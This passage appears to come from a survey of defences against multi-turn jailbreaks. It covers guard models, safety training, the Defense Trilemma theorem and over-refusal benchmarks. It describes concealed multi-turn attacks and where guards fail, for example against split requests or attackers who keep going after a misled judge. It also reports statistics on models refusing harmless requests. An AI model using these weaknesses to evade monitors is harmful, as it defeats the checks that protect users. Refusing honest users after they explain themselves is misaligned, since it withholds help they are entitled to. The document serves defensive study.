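| | MUSE-D | 14.5% | 47.5% | 75.5 | 89.6 | 7.83 |

Most of the gain came from DPO itself. On the two Llama models, MUSE-D's advantage over plain DPO was at most three points. The exception was ActorAttack on Qwen2.5-7B, where MUSE-D's ASR was 24 points lower than plain DPO's. On MT-Bench, MUSE-D scored 0.04 to 0.25 points lower than plain DPO on all three models. Yan and colleagues describe the ability losses as statistically insignificant, and each is small, but MT-Bench is the only one of these tests that grades free-form conversation. They did not run an over-refusal test.

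MUSE-D also made some single-message attacks less successful. The success rate of an attack that translates requests into other languages fell from 80.0% to 42.5% on Llama-3-8B but stayed at about 75% on Qwen.

### Separating preparation from harm

He, Wen and colleagues (2026) review these defences in *Not All Turns Matter* and argue that most of them can miss risk that builds up slowly, or respond to it so broadly that the model becomes less helpful. Supervised training on whole dialogues needs a careful mix of helpful data to avoid over-refusal. MUSE-D replaces risky replies with safer ones but does not identify which earlier turns caused the risk.

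Their own defence, TRACE, was published in May 2026 and is unrelated to the August and October 2026 methods of the same name. It takes a successful attack, removes one earlier exchange, keeps the last question and has the model answer again. If the new answer is safe, the missing exchange was critical. In the attacks they analysed, 47.1% of the earlier turns were critical. Removing any one of the others did not stop the attack, so a penalty on every turn would often have fallen on replies that did not matter.

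The test is approximate, as He and colleagues acknowledge. If two turns each supply the same necessary information, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both look redundant.

They then treat critical turns in two ways. Where the reply was harmless in itself, a language model rewrites it to stay helpful while limiting its scope and warning about misuse. In the invoice dialogue, the rewritten reply would still discuss weak checks, but would focus on how to fix them. Where the reply was already harmful, the rewrite is a refusal or a safer alternative. The training set has 2,248 examples of the first kind and 4,777 of the second, and DPO trains the model to prefer the rewrites.

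The table gives their results on Qwen2.5-7B in per cent.

| Training | ActorAttack ASR | MUSE attack ASR | He and colleagues' attack ASR | WildGuard ASR, disguised | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 51.6 | 87.8 | 36.4 | 86.5 | 34.2 |
| SafeMTData | 3.1 | 9.4 | 28.3 | 41.8 | 81.0 | 32.6 |
| MUSE-D | 30.8 | 6.3 | 50.9 | 13.4 | 82.5 | 32.8 |
| New defence, harmful replies only | 17.6 | 1.3 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 83.5 | 32.0 |
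| New defence, both kinds | 15.7 | 1.9 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 84.5 | 35.6 |

The full defence did well against all three multi-turn attacks, including two that were not used to generate its training data. Training on SafeMTData still worked much better against ActorAttack, the source of that data, but it made disguised single-message attacks slightly more successful.

Yan and colleagues' original tests found that MUSE-D protected Qwen2.5-7B well against ActorAttack but poorly against their own attack, while He and colleagues found the reverse. The two teams used different attacker models and judges, and He and colleagues trained their own copy on the published data. It is therefore uncertain how well MUSE-D protects against unfamiliar attacks. A comparison in autumn 2026 trained MTSA and MUSE-D on the same data.

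The evidence for treating harmless-looking turns separately is also weak. When they were added, ActorAttack succeeded in three fewer conversations out of 159, He and colleagues' attack in one fewer, and the MUSE attack in one more. Chance could easily produce such differences. The 3.6-point gain on GPQA, a test of 448 difficult science questions, is about 16 questions and could also be due to chance.

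He and colleagues conclude that their method avoids over-refusal, but they measured only knowledge, mathematics and science scores, which do not measure it. Rewriting the early replies to stay helpful is a sensible way to protect honest users, but a test on harmless questions is needed to show whether it does.

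## 2025 and 2026: guard models that read the whole conversation

After a new attack appears, a developer who relies on safety training has to train the model again and check that nothing else has got worse. A developer who uses a guard model can update the guard separately, without changing the main model's weights or knowledge. However, the guard blocks some harmless conversations, delays replies and uses computing power on every message, though nearly all messages are harmless.

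Many guards judge one message at a time. In a made-up example, such a guard scores messages for harm from 0 to 1, blocks at 0.5, and gives the five messages of the invoice-fraud dialogue 0.05, 0.15, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.45. It blocks nothing, so the user gets a finished fraud email. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would stop the user at the third message, but it would also stop an auditor who asks which false invoices get past a firm's checks.

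*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines this kind of failure as one where the conversation as a whole breaks the rules, every turn scores below the threshold when judged alone, and a scorer with access to the earlier turns could have scored it above its own threshold. A session-level guard is meant to be that scorer, but it reads only one conversation, so it can't catch a user who spreads a request over several.

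### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-known guards in commercial use protect Anthropic's Claude models. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. A language model wrote training examples from these rules, and the researchers used them to train two classifiers. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway.

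NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts* reports an automated test with 10,000 synthetic attack prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which the classifiers cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 86% to 4.4%. The test covered jailbreaks in general and does not show how the classifiers handle concealed multi-turn requests. Anthropic also invited 183 outside researchers to search an early prototype for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on many harmful questions.

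According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, participants in a bug bounty programme later found one universal jailbreak. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

The answer classifier judged the answer without the messages that led to it. It could therefore miss concealed requests, because an answer can look harmless alone when the user's earlier messages supply its real meaning. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation.

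Running a large classifier over every exchange takes a lot of compute, so the new system works in stages. A classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. To use invented numbers again, if the first check took 1 unit of compute, the second took 20, and one exchange in ten reached the second, the average would be 3 units per exchange, instead of 20 for running the second on everything. The researchers also trained linear probes, which read Claude's activations and add very little compute because Claude produces those activations anyway.

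The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the system uses 5.4 times less compute than the researchers' baseline exchange classifier and has a refusal rate of 0.036% on real traffic. That rate is about a tenth of the increase in refusals that the first system caused. The compute figures can't be compared this way, because the first system's 23.7% increase is relative to Claude with no classifier, while the 5.4-fold reduction is relative to another classifier.

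The system resisted attacks well, but the standard for a successful attack was high. In more than 560,000 test queries, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. This does not rule out an attack that worked on seven. The first system's tests, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, also required detail. The grader had to compare an answer with a list of expected topics and require a minimum number of them. This is a sensible way to measure serious help with a weapon, the main danger Anthropic had in mind, but a poor guide to how often a user would get a fraud email or a stalking plan. A guard for such everyday harms would probably also block more harmless conversations, because ordinary people discuss these subjects far more often.

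### DeepContext's running memory

A guard that rereads the whole conversation at every turn has more to read each time. Over a ten-turn conversation with 300 tokens per turn, it reads 16,500 tokens in total, compared with 3,000 if it read each turn once. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a guard that reads each message once and keeps a memory of what came before.

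A small language model first turns the user's message into a list of 1,024 numbers, giving more weight to words that tend to matter for safety. A recurrent network then uses this list to update the memory, which has 2,048 numbers:

h_t = (1 − z_t) h_{t−1} + z_t h̃_t

Here h_{t−1} is the memory after the previous turn, h̃_t is a candidate for the new memory, and z_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the candidate to use. The network computes h̃_t and z_t from the new message and the old memory. A final classifier takes the memory and the new message as input, so an openly harmful request can trigger it immediately.

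Suppose the memory were a single number for suspicion, starting at 0.2. When a worrying message arrives, the network's proposed value is 0.8 and z is 0.5, so the memory rises to 0.5. The user then makes small talk. The proposed value is now 0.1, but the network also sets z to 0.1, so the memory falls only to 0.46. A guard that reads only recent messages would no longer read the worrying one after enough small talk.

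Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. They tested it on 210 multi-turn attacks, including 35 Red Queen dialogues and 70 by human testers, and on 800 harmless conversations. They report precision, the share of flagged conversations that were attacks, but not false-positive rates, which can be calculated from the other figures.

| Guard | Attacks detected | Precision | Harmless conversations flagged (calculated) | Average turn of detection | Delay per turn |
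|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 86% | 3.5% | 4.24 | 19 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 76% | 5.0% | 5.83 | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 83% | 3.1% | 5.03 | 125 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 65% | 5.9% | 6.09 | 43 ms |
| AWS guardrail | 40% | 36% | 18.7% | 5.61 | 235 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 36% | 84% | 1.8% | 3.12 | 64 ms |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 11% | 62% | 1.8% | 8.00 | 77 ms |

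DeepContext detected the most attacks by a wide margin, and its 19-millisecond delay is too short for a user to notice. Qwen3Guard detected attacks earlier on average, but that is not a real advantage if, as Albrethsen and colleagues suspect, it mostly caught attacks that were obvious from the start.

A false-positive rate of 3.5% is a bigger problem in ordinary use than in the test, where a fifth of the conversations were attacks, because the usual share is far smaller. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, DeepContext would catch 83 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 conversations and flag about 3,500 harmless conversations. About 98% of its alarms would be false. A provider could use such alarms to trigger a second check, as Anthropic does, but could hardly use them to end conversations.

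The test may also make DeepContext look better than it is. The attacks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations a median of four, so a guard could score better just by flagging more readily as a conversation gets longer. The harmless conversations were general chat, instruction following and requests to use software tools, and few of them probably resemble an honest person's questions about a crime.

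Albrethsen and colleagues also found that no existing guard they tested did better with the whole conversation than with its last five messages. Llama Guard 4's F1 score, a combined measure of detection and precision, was 0.42 with the whole conversation and 0.51 with the last five messages. The researchers think the harmless early turns dilute the evidence. Giving a guard the full history is therefore not enough if the guard hasn't been trained to use it.

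### Scoring drift, disclosure and softened refusals

DeepContext's memory is hard to interpret, and an operator who wants to know why it flagged a customer will learn little from 2,048 numbers. The framework that Mishra and colleagues published in July 2026 starts from three signals that a person can read:

- Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from the user's opening purpose, using the angle between their representations.
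- Disclosure tracks what the model has revealed about each person, organisation or place. Sensitive details count for more, and the score rises faster as a profile nears completion.
- Softened refusals show up as a downward trend in how often the model refuses or hedges over the last six turns.

The simplest version of the guard scales each of the three signals from 0 to 1, adds them with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, and gives a warning if the total reaches 0.45. Signals of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would give 0.14 + 0.225 + 0.12 = 0.485, enough for a warning.

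Mishra and colleagues tested the guard on 1,200 eight-turn conversations built from templates. Half were attacks, and the other half were harmless conversations matched to each attack type in number, topic and length. This is a much fairer test than comparing attacks with general chat. With a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks, the simple sum flagged 67% of the harmless conversations. One reason was that the disclosure signal counted every name and place, and some harmless conversations discussed historical figures such as Marie Curie.

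The researchers then trained a small recurrent network, CRA-Net, on the signals and a few other features. It flagged only 0.8% of the twins. But after a language model reworded the templates, the network flagged 42.5%, so it had learned much of the original wording. A second version, trained to ignore the type of attack, flagged 17.5% of the reworded twins.

Setting the threshold was just as difficult. The researchers later expanded the benchmark to five attack types and ran the second version on ordinary conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats. With a threshold of 0.476 the guard flagged all of them, and with 0.492 it flagged none. A provider could hardly rely on a guard whose results change this much when the threshold moves by 0.016.

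The accompanying detection rates can't both be right either. The paper gives 90% at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one, on the same test set, but raising a threshold can't make a guard flag more attacks. In a different comparison with the same version, the text gives a false-positive rate of 0%, while the table gives 60%.

In the first of two further tests on unfamiliar attacks, the researchers applied CRA-Net to 750 three-turn attacks by people and 222 ordinary chats of the same length. It ranked attacks above harmless chats 92% of the time, but with the threshold from the synthetic data it detected only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the chats. Qwen3Guard, reading the full transcripts, ranked attacks above harmless chats 99.7% of the time without any training on this benchmark. Because the attacks and the chats came from different collections, some of this success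 may reflect differences in style.

In the second test, they left one attack type out of training and then tested the network on it. The second version ranked attacks that split a request into fragments correctly only 26% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a serious weakness because session-level guards are meant to catch split requests.

The guard is also slower than the network alone, which takes 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation. Computing the three signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation and 1.7 seconds per turn in a 128-turn conversation. When the second version detected an attack in the original benchmark, an average of 3.65 of the eight turns remained.

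### Compressing the conversation first

*Defensive M2S* (Kim, January 2026) shortens the conversation before a guard reads it. The method deletes the model's replies and puts the user's messages into one short list, which the guard reads as a single message. On *SafeDialBench* dialogues, this cut Qwen3Guard's input from 3,231 tokens to 173, or by 94.6%.

Kim trained three guard models on 779 long conversations, either in full or in one of three list formats. The table gives the share of 2,037 attack dialogues that each detected, averaged over three training runs.

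| Guard | Full conversation | List with dashes | Numbered list | Laid out as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

The paper's main result, Qwen3Guard's rise from 54.9% to 93.8%, depends entirely on the dashes. When numbers replaced them, the same guard detected only a third of the attacks, although the words were identical. Compression also made the other two guards worse in every format. Qwen3Guard scored exactly 54.9% in all three runs on full conversations, which would be unlikely if that training had changed the guard, so the baseline may be the original model.

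There is little data on false positives. The *SafeDialBench* test included no harmless dialogues, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Kim measured false positives only for Llama Guard, on 93 harmless conversations, and each of the two list formats wrongly flagged one (1.1%). Kim did not measure the delay, though reading a twentieth of the text should shorten it.

Deleting the model's replies is risky when defending against the attacks that matter most here. Red Queen's stories are mostly in the user's own words, so a list of the user's messages would preserve them. But in Crescendo, the user often refers to what the model has just written, and a message such as "expand on the second point" can't be understood without the reply. Kim acknowledges that the method can miss cases where the model has begun to comply.

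### THRD and its 18.8% over-refusal rate

The guards so far need training. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, avoided it by giving a language model a series of instructions at every turn. Their June 2026 system combines three judgements:

1. One prompt rates the current message from 1 to 5 for risk.
2. Another reads the history and decides whether it is heading towards harm.
3. A third decides whether the model's last reply could help someone cause harm. This judgement affects the next turn, so it doesn't stop the reply itself.

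The score for a turn is:

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × √(α J_h² + β J_r²)

R is the rating of the current message. J_h and J_r are the warnings from the history and the last reply, weighted by α and β. Each warning is either 0 or a fixed positive number. If scores keep rising, the system adds a penalty. The model answers normally at scores up to 2.0, answers under extra safety instructions at scores up to 3.5, and refuses above that.

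Suppose both weights are 1 and a warning also counts as 1. With no warnings, the model answers a message rated 3 carefully. With both warnings, the square root is 1.41 and the bracket is 0.5, so F is 3.71 and the model refuses. The model can therefore answer a message early in a conversation and refuse the same message later. For a message rated 5, the bracket is 0 because the system refuses it regardless of history.

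For comparison, Ma and colleagues applied PROACT and SAGE, two defences designed for single messages, to each turn separately. Both attacks adapt to the model's replies, and Tempest also explores many possible continuations at once. The attack columns give results on HarmBench requests, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Defence | X-Teaming ASR | Tempest ASR | XSTest refusals | MMLU | GSM8K |
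|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 100 | 84.3 | 9.6 | 82.0 | 92.9 |
| | PROACT | 63.5 | 2.6 | 19.7 | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| | SAGE | 86.2 | 4.9 | 61.2 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| | THRD | 4.0 | 2.1 | 12.4 | 81.7 | 92.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | none | 86.7 | 84.7 | 16.0 | 72.4 | 83.4 |
| | PROACT | 47.4 | 2.4 | 16.8 | 71.4 | 82.8 |
| | SAGE | 17.5 | 6.7 | 99.6 | 60.6 | 74.2 |
| | THRD | 1.6 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 70.9 | 82.5 |

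THRD stopped nearly all the attacks, including X-Teaming, which the single-message defences mostly failed to stop on Qwen. It refused the opening message in only 18% of the X-Teaming attacks on Qwen and 29% of those on Llama. Most of its first refusals came at the second turn.

Llama refused 16.0% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts without THRD and 18.8% with it, a difference of seven prompts. Ma and colleagues traced the false alarms mainly to the first prompt, which reacted to words such as "kill" in harmless questions, rather than to the part that tracks history. They tried three rewordings that focused the prompt on a request's structure instead of single words, and the best one brought Qwen's over-refusal rate to 12.4%.

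After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in that conversation. This may be its larger drawback, and XSTest can't measure it. If THRD wrongly refused 1% of harmless messages, and these errors were independent, nearly 10% of harmless ten-turn conversations would end early. The user could not explain what they meant, because the system would never read the explanation. The rule doesn't seem worth having in a general chatbot, because removing it raised X-Teaming's success rate on Llama only from 1.6% to 5.2%, whereas removing the history check raised it to 26.1%.

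THRD is also slow. On a consumer graphics card, its checks took about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama, and most of that time went to rereading the conversation history. Faster hardware would help, but for now THRD suits services where people can wait.

### Guards under live attack, and D-Judge

A good guard that judges each turn separately can protect better than a weak one that uses the conversation history. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five adaptive multi-turn attacks against GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time on average with no defence, and between 40.4% and 48.1% of the time with three guards that judged turns separately. With Neural Barrier Function and Temporal Context Awareness, two detectors that carry risk forward from earlier turns, the rates were 50.2% and 54.2%. The guards also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't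 show that tracking risk across turns is useless.

Gong and colleagues' own defence, D-Judge (June 2026), misleads automated attacks instead of detecting them. Many of these attacks, including X-Teaming, use a judge model to score each reply for harm, and rewrite any message that fails to raise the score. D-Judge rewrites the defended model's replies so that they sound more harmful but mean the same. The attacker's judge then gives higher scores even though the attack has made no progress, so the attack continues with an approach that isn't working or stops because the score wrongly indicates success.

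The rewriter is a 4-billion-parameter model. Gong and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and then DPO to train it on pairs of equivalent answers that Llama Guard had scored differently. A separate check accepts a rewrite only if it and the original imply each other.

D-Judge cut the average attack success rate to 8.6%. X-Teaming remained the strongest attack, though its rate fell from 73.0% to 17.0%. When the researchers let X-Teaming continue after its judge had classified the attack as successful, the rate rose to 30.8%. A fair part of the protection therefore depends on attackers stopping too soon, and an attacker who knows about the defence can keep going.

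D-Judge has a narrower use than a guard model. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little protection against someone who prepares the messages on another model and then sends them. A human attacker who reads the replies needs no judge and would probably notice that they contained nothing useful. If the model wrote a harmful answer, D-Judge would pass it on, because it preserves meaning.

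D-Judge causes no refusals, but it rewrites every user's answers. The average MT-Bench score fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10. Part of that drop may not reflect worse answers, because a language model does the grading and D-Judge trains its rewriter to mislead such judges. Scores barely changed on a test of exact instruction following. The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and needs 1.5 attempts on average in an ordinary conversation, so a 300-token reply would arrive about 2.4 seconds late.

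### Does the defence trilemma rule out a perfect guard?

With so many imperfect defences, one might suspect that a perfect one is impossible. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved in April 2026 that it is, for one class of defences. They consider a wrapper that rewrites a prompt before the model sees it. The theorem uses these terms:

- X is the space of all prompts. It must be connected, which means it doesn't fall into separate pieces, and any two different prompts must have neighbourhoods that do not overlap.
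- f(x) measures how harmful the model's behaviour is on prompt x. It must be continuous, so that a small change in the prompt makes only a small change in harm. A prompt is safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ, and both safe prompts and prompts above τ must exist.
- D(x) is the rewritten prompt. D must also be continuous, and it must leave every safe prompt unchanged.

Under these conditions, some prompt z has f(z) = τ and D(z) = z. This prompt is exactly on the threshold, and the wrapper leaves it unchanged, so no such wrapper can bring every prompt below the threshold.

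For the proof, let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The wrapper D must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. Since D is continuous, it can't jump at 0.5, so it must leave 0.5 unchanged too.

For a conversation, Bhatt and colleagues allow f and D to differ at every turn and to depend on everything said before. If the same conditions hold at each turn, each turn has its own prompt z_t that lies on the threshold and passes through unchanged. The multi-turn theorem applies the single-turn result at every turn, and it doesn't show that longer conversations make defence harder.

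It is also weaker than it may sound because, as the researchers point out, the surviving prompt does no damage if behaviour exactly on the threshold is a polite refusal. They have a stronger result in which a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts survives, but only if harm rises faster near the threshold than the rewriting can offset. The multi-turn theorem does not include that result.

A guard that blocks prompts does not meet the theorem's assumptions. In the example with numbers, a guard could leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged and replace every other prompt with 0, which stands for a refusal. Every result is then safe, and no safe prompt has changed. The theorem does not apply because the guard's output jumps at 0.5, where 0.4999 stays 0.4999 but 0.5 becomes 0. Even a guard with a smoothly varying risk score makes this jump when it turns the score into a decision to block. Bhatt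 and colleagues exclude hard classifiers, filters on the model's output and systems that may reject a prompt. Constitutional Classifiers and THRD can refuse, and D-Judge changes outputs, so the theorem covers none of them.

This does not make a perfect guard achievable in practice, because the guard in the example uses the exact f. A real guard has to estimate harm from text, so it misses some harmful text and flags some that is harmless. The theorem does not establish how large those errors must be.

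Real prompts also consist of separate tokens, so they may not form a connected space. Bhatt and colleagues proved that, for a finite set of prompts, a wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This separate result does not assume continuity. A blocking guard merges prompts in this way by design when it gives the same refusal to different harmful requests.

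## August 2025 to spring 2026: harmless users who explain what they mean

Sometimes an honest person asks for something that sounds harmful and explains why only after the model refuses. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media. The model refuses, which is reasonable because scammers ask the same thing. The user then says they are taking a course in social media marketing. A good model would now explain how parody accounts and brand voices work, without helping anyone deceive the public figure's followers.

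Users who conceal harmful requests also give respectable reasons for them, so a model trained to refuse such requests, for example on Red Queen Guard, may keep refusing an honest user who has explained what they mean. THRD certainly would, because it never lifts a refusal.

### Why single prompts are a weak check

XSTest and the other common over-refusal tests stop after one reply, so the user never gets to explain. They can also miss the effects of a multi-turn defence. A defence that handles the first message normally but treats the second as suspicious, as THRD often did, would pass these tests.

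*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces a single-prompt test, XSB, and a multi-turn companion. XSB has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts in 12 categories, such as figurative language, historical events and role play. The researchers graded four models' answers by hand. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the safe prompts, Llama-3.3-70B 5.4% and DeepSeek-Coder 21.1%. The paper's table gives 27.4% for Qwen2-VL, which matches the average of its figures for the 12 categories. The text gives 57.2%, which is probably a mistake.

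The multi-turn companion, MS-XSB, has 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each. A scenario might be a translation exercise, an ethics course or a game, and each prompt is safe within its scenario but often unsafe outside it. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 70% of the first five prompts but 56% of all 20, which works out to about 51% of the last 15. Qwen2-VL started below 40% and fell to 27%.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to errors that build up as the models' own replies become part of the context. Their procedure may be another cause. The model receives the scenario with the first prompt, but from the second turn it gets only the new prompt and up to four of its own latest replies. By the twentieth turn, it no longer sees the text that made the prompt safe unless those replies repeat it, so a refusal may be the right response to the text it does see.

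MS-XSB also states the scenario at the start, before the model has refused a request. It therefore tests whether the model keeps track of context, not whether an explanation can reverse a refusal.

### CarryOnBench

Zheng and colleagues designed CarryOnBench, released in April 2026, to test that recovery. They paired each of 398 harmful-sounding requests with a harmless purpose. A language model played the user, following a plan that fixed the type of each message. The user could clarify by explaining the purpose, asking again with the purpose attached, or moving to a related question. In a third of the conversations, the user never clarified and only argued, reworded the request, or said things like "I see".

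The benchmark has 5,970 such conversations, and the researchers ran them on 14 models. Each conversation has 4 to 12 turns, counting user and assistant messages separately, so the user sends two to six messages, four on average.

For each harmless purpose, they wrote a checklist of about 18 pieces of information that would help the user. A model's usefulness score is the share of the checklist that its replies cover. Another language model rated each reply for harm from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as harmful. Each conversation received the rating of its worst reply.

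The first replies covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of the checklist, depending on the model. When the user stated the purpose in the opening message, the range was 25.1% to 72.1%. The models therefore had much of the missing information and withheld it because the purpose was unclear. The table shows percentages for seven of the 14 models, rounded to whole numbers. The last two columns give the share of conversations with a harmful reply.

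| Model | Checklist, first reply | Checklist, purpose stated at once | Checklist, user clarifies later | Checklist, user never clarifies | Harmful, first reply | Harmful, user clarifies later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 25 | 53 | 15 | 6 | 29 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 13 | 36 | 37 | 18 | 14 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 46 | 50 | 29 | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 | 68 | 66 | 44 | 25 | 66 |
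| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31 | 71 | 75 | 50 | 9 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31 | 63 | 65 | 43 | 4 | 22 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38 | 72 | 75 | 49 | 8 | 27 |

When the user clarified later, 13 of the 14 models covered at least as much as when the user stated the purpose at once. But the conversation score adds up what the model provided over several replies, while the other score comes from a single reply, so this doesn't mean that explaining late works better. A fairer comparison is with conversations of the same length without clarification. Conversations with clarification scored 17 to 37 points higher than those, depending on the model.

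The type of message also mattered. Replies to a plain explanation of the purpose covered 16.4 points more of the checklist than the same model's average reply, and their harm rating was 0.32 higher. Repeating the request with the purpose attached added nearly as much information (14.9 points) but raised the harm rating by 0.84. Arguing or rewording the request lowered usefulness by 7.1 points and made the replies no safer. For an honest user who has been refused, explaining the purpose is therefore a better response than complaining.

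### Did an initial refusal keep the conversation safer?

Zheng and colleagues grouped the conversations by how useful the first reply was. Those that began with a hard refusal ended with about the same average harm rating as the rest, between 3.0 and 3.3. They conclude that a hard refusal at the first turn gives no lasting safety advantage.

That claim is a little too strong. In their statistical model, which controls for the number of clarifications and the length of the conversation, a first reply rated one point safer went with a conversation rated 0.56 points safer. Part of that link is automatic, because a harmful first reply guarantees a high harm rating for the whole conversation. The grouping is also flawed, because it counts any first reply that covered nothing on the checklist as a "hard refusal", which would include a harmful answer with no value for the honest purpose. The safer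 conclusion is that an opening refusal is a weak predictor of what a model will do three messages later.

Harm rose with clarification on all 14 models, but by very different amounts. The share of conversations with a harmful reply rose from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some of the rise comes from scoring each conversation by its worst reply, since longer conversations have more replies that could be harmful. GPT-5.4's average rating rose from 1.4 to 2.7 when the user clarified and to 2.1 when the user did not. The harm judge's prompt includes only one instruction and one reply, not the user's verified purpose, so the judge may have rated some answers as harmful that the explanation justified.

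### A dishonest user can give the same explanation

Every user in CarryOnBench is honest by design, with a harmless purpose taken from an earlier dataset in which 21 people judged each request in its context. In real use, nobody has checked the user's stated purpose, and someone planning a scam can also say they are taking a marketing course. A model that accepted every such story would get an excellent usefulness score on the benchmark.

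The harm ratings are more informative about attackers than the usefulness scores are. A model sees only the text, so a liar who typed the same messages would get the same replies. The last column of the table is therefore a rough guide to how often a false explanation would succeed. A real attacker would probably do better, because the simulated users steer towards their harmless purpose, while an attacker would steer towards the harmful detail. Claude Haiku 4.5's results are encouraging on this reading, because it gave honest users far more information with a small increase in harmful replies.

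CarryOnBench also does not show whether training against concealed requests makes recovery worse, because none of its 14 models was trained with Red Queen Guard, X-Boundary or a similar defence. Researchers could test this by running the conversations on one model before and after such training. They would also need matched conversations in which the user tells the same story and then asks for something that the story does not justify. A well-defended model would help the user in the original conversations and refuse the last request in the matched ones.

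### Do models that refuse more comply less?

Developers could defend frustrating some users if refusing more often reliably made models safer. Al Hasan and Biswas examined whether it does in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (May 2026), an audit of 21 downloadable models. They collected 7.1 million answers to prompts from four existing test sets, and two judge models classified each answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

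They found almost no correlation (−0.032) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. These are some of the results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

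Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both counts, and Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both. A high refusal rate does not guarantee that a model is safe.

But the near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata. The full OR-Bench results, which list 22 models instead of 21, give a correlation of −0.02. Without Airavata it is about −0.38, so among the other models, those that refused more harmless prompts tended to comply with fewer harmful ones. With so few models, that could be chance. Cui and colleagues found a much stronger link in 2024, but they compared refusals of safe prompts with refusals of toxic ones. A model can fail to refuse a toxic prompt and still give a safe answer.

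The refusal figures are also more reliable than the harm figures. The two judges' refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their rates of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Al Hasan and Biswas tried to determine which judge was better by checking 50 answers on which the two disagreed. They report that the human label matched one judge 47 times and the other 41 times, which is impossible if the judges disagreed on all 50.

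All the prompts in the audit are single messages, so, like XSB, it doesn't test multi-turn conversations. It does show that developers can keep both error rates low on single messages, at least as these judges measured them.

### Safe completions

In August 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) described the safety training that OpenAI had used for GPT-5. This method rewards the model for being as helpful as possible within the safety rules, whatever the user's purpose. Under the earlier method, refusal training, a model decides from the prompt whether the user means harm, then either helps fully or refuses. That works poorly for dual-use requests, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose.

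In the first stage, a model with the written safety policy in front of it chooses among a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. The model in training learns from these examples without seeing the policy. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward for an answer is:

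r = h × s

Here s is the safety of the answer, from 0 (a serious violation of the policy) to 1 (full compliance), and h is its helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. An answer can count as helpful if it does what the user asked or offers a useful alternative.

Suppose a user asks which false invoices get past a small firm's checks. Ready-made fake invoices might have h = 0.9 and s = 0, for a reward of 0 (all scores here are invented). A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of common invoice frauds and how to catch them might have h = 0.7 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.7. Training favours the explanation, which is useful to an auditor and gives a fraudster fairly little.

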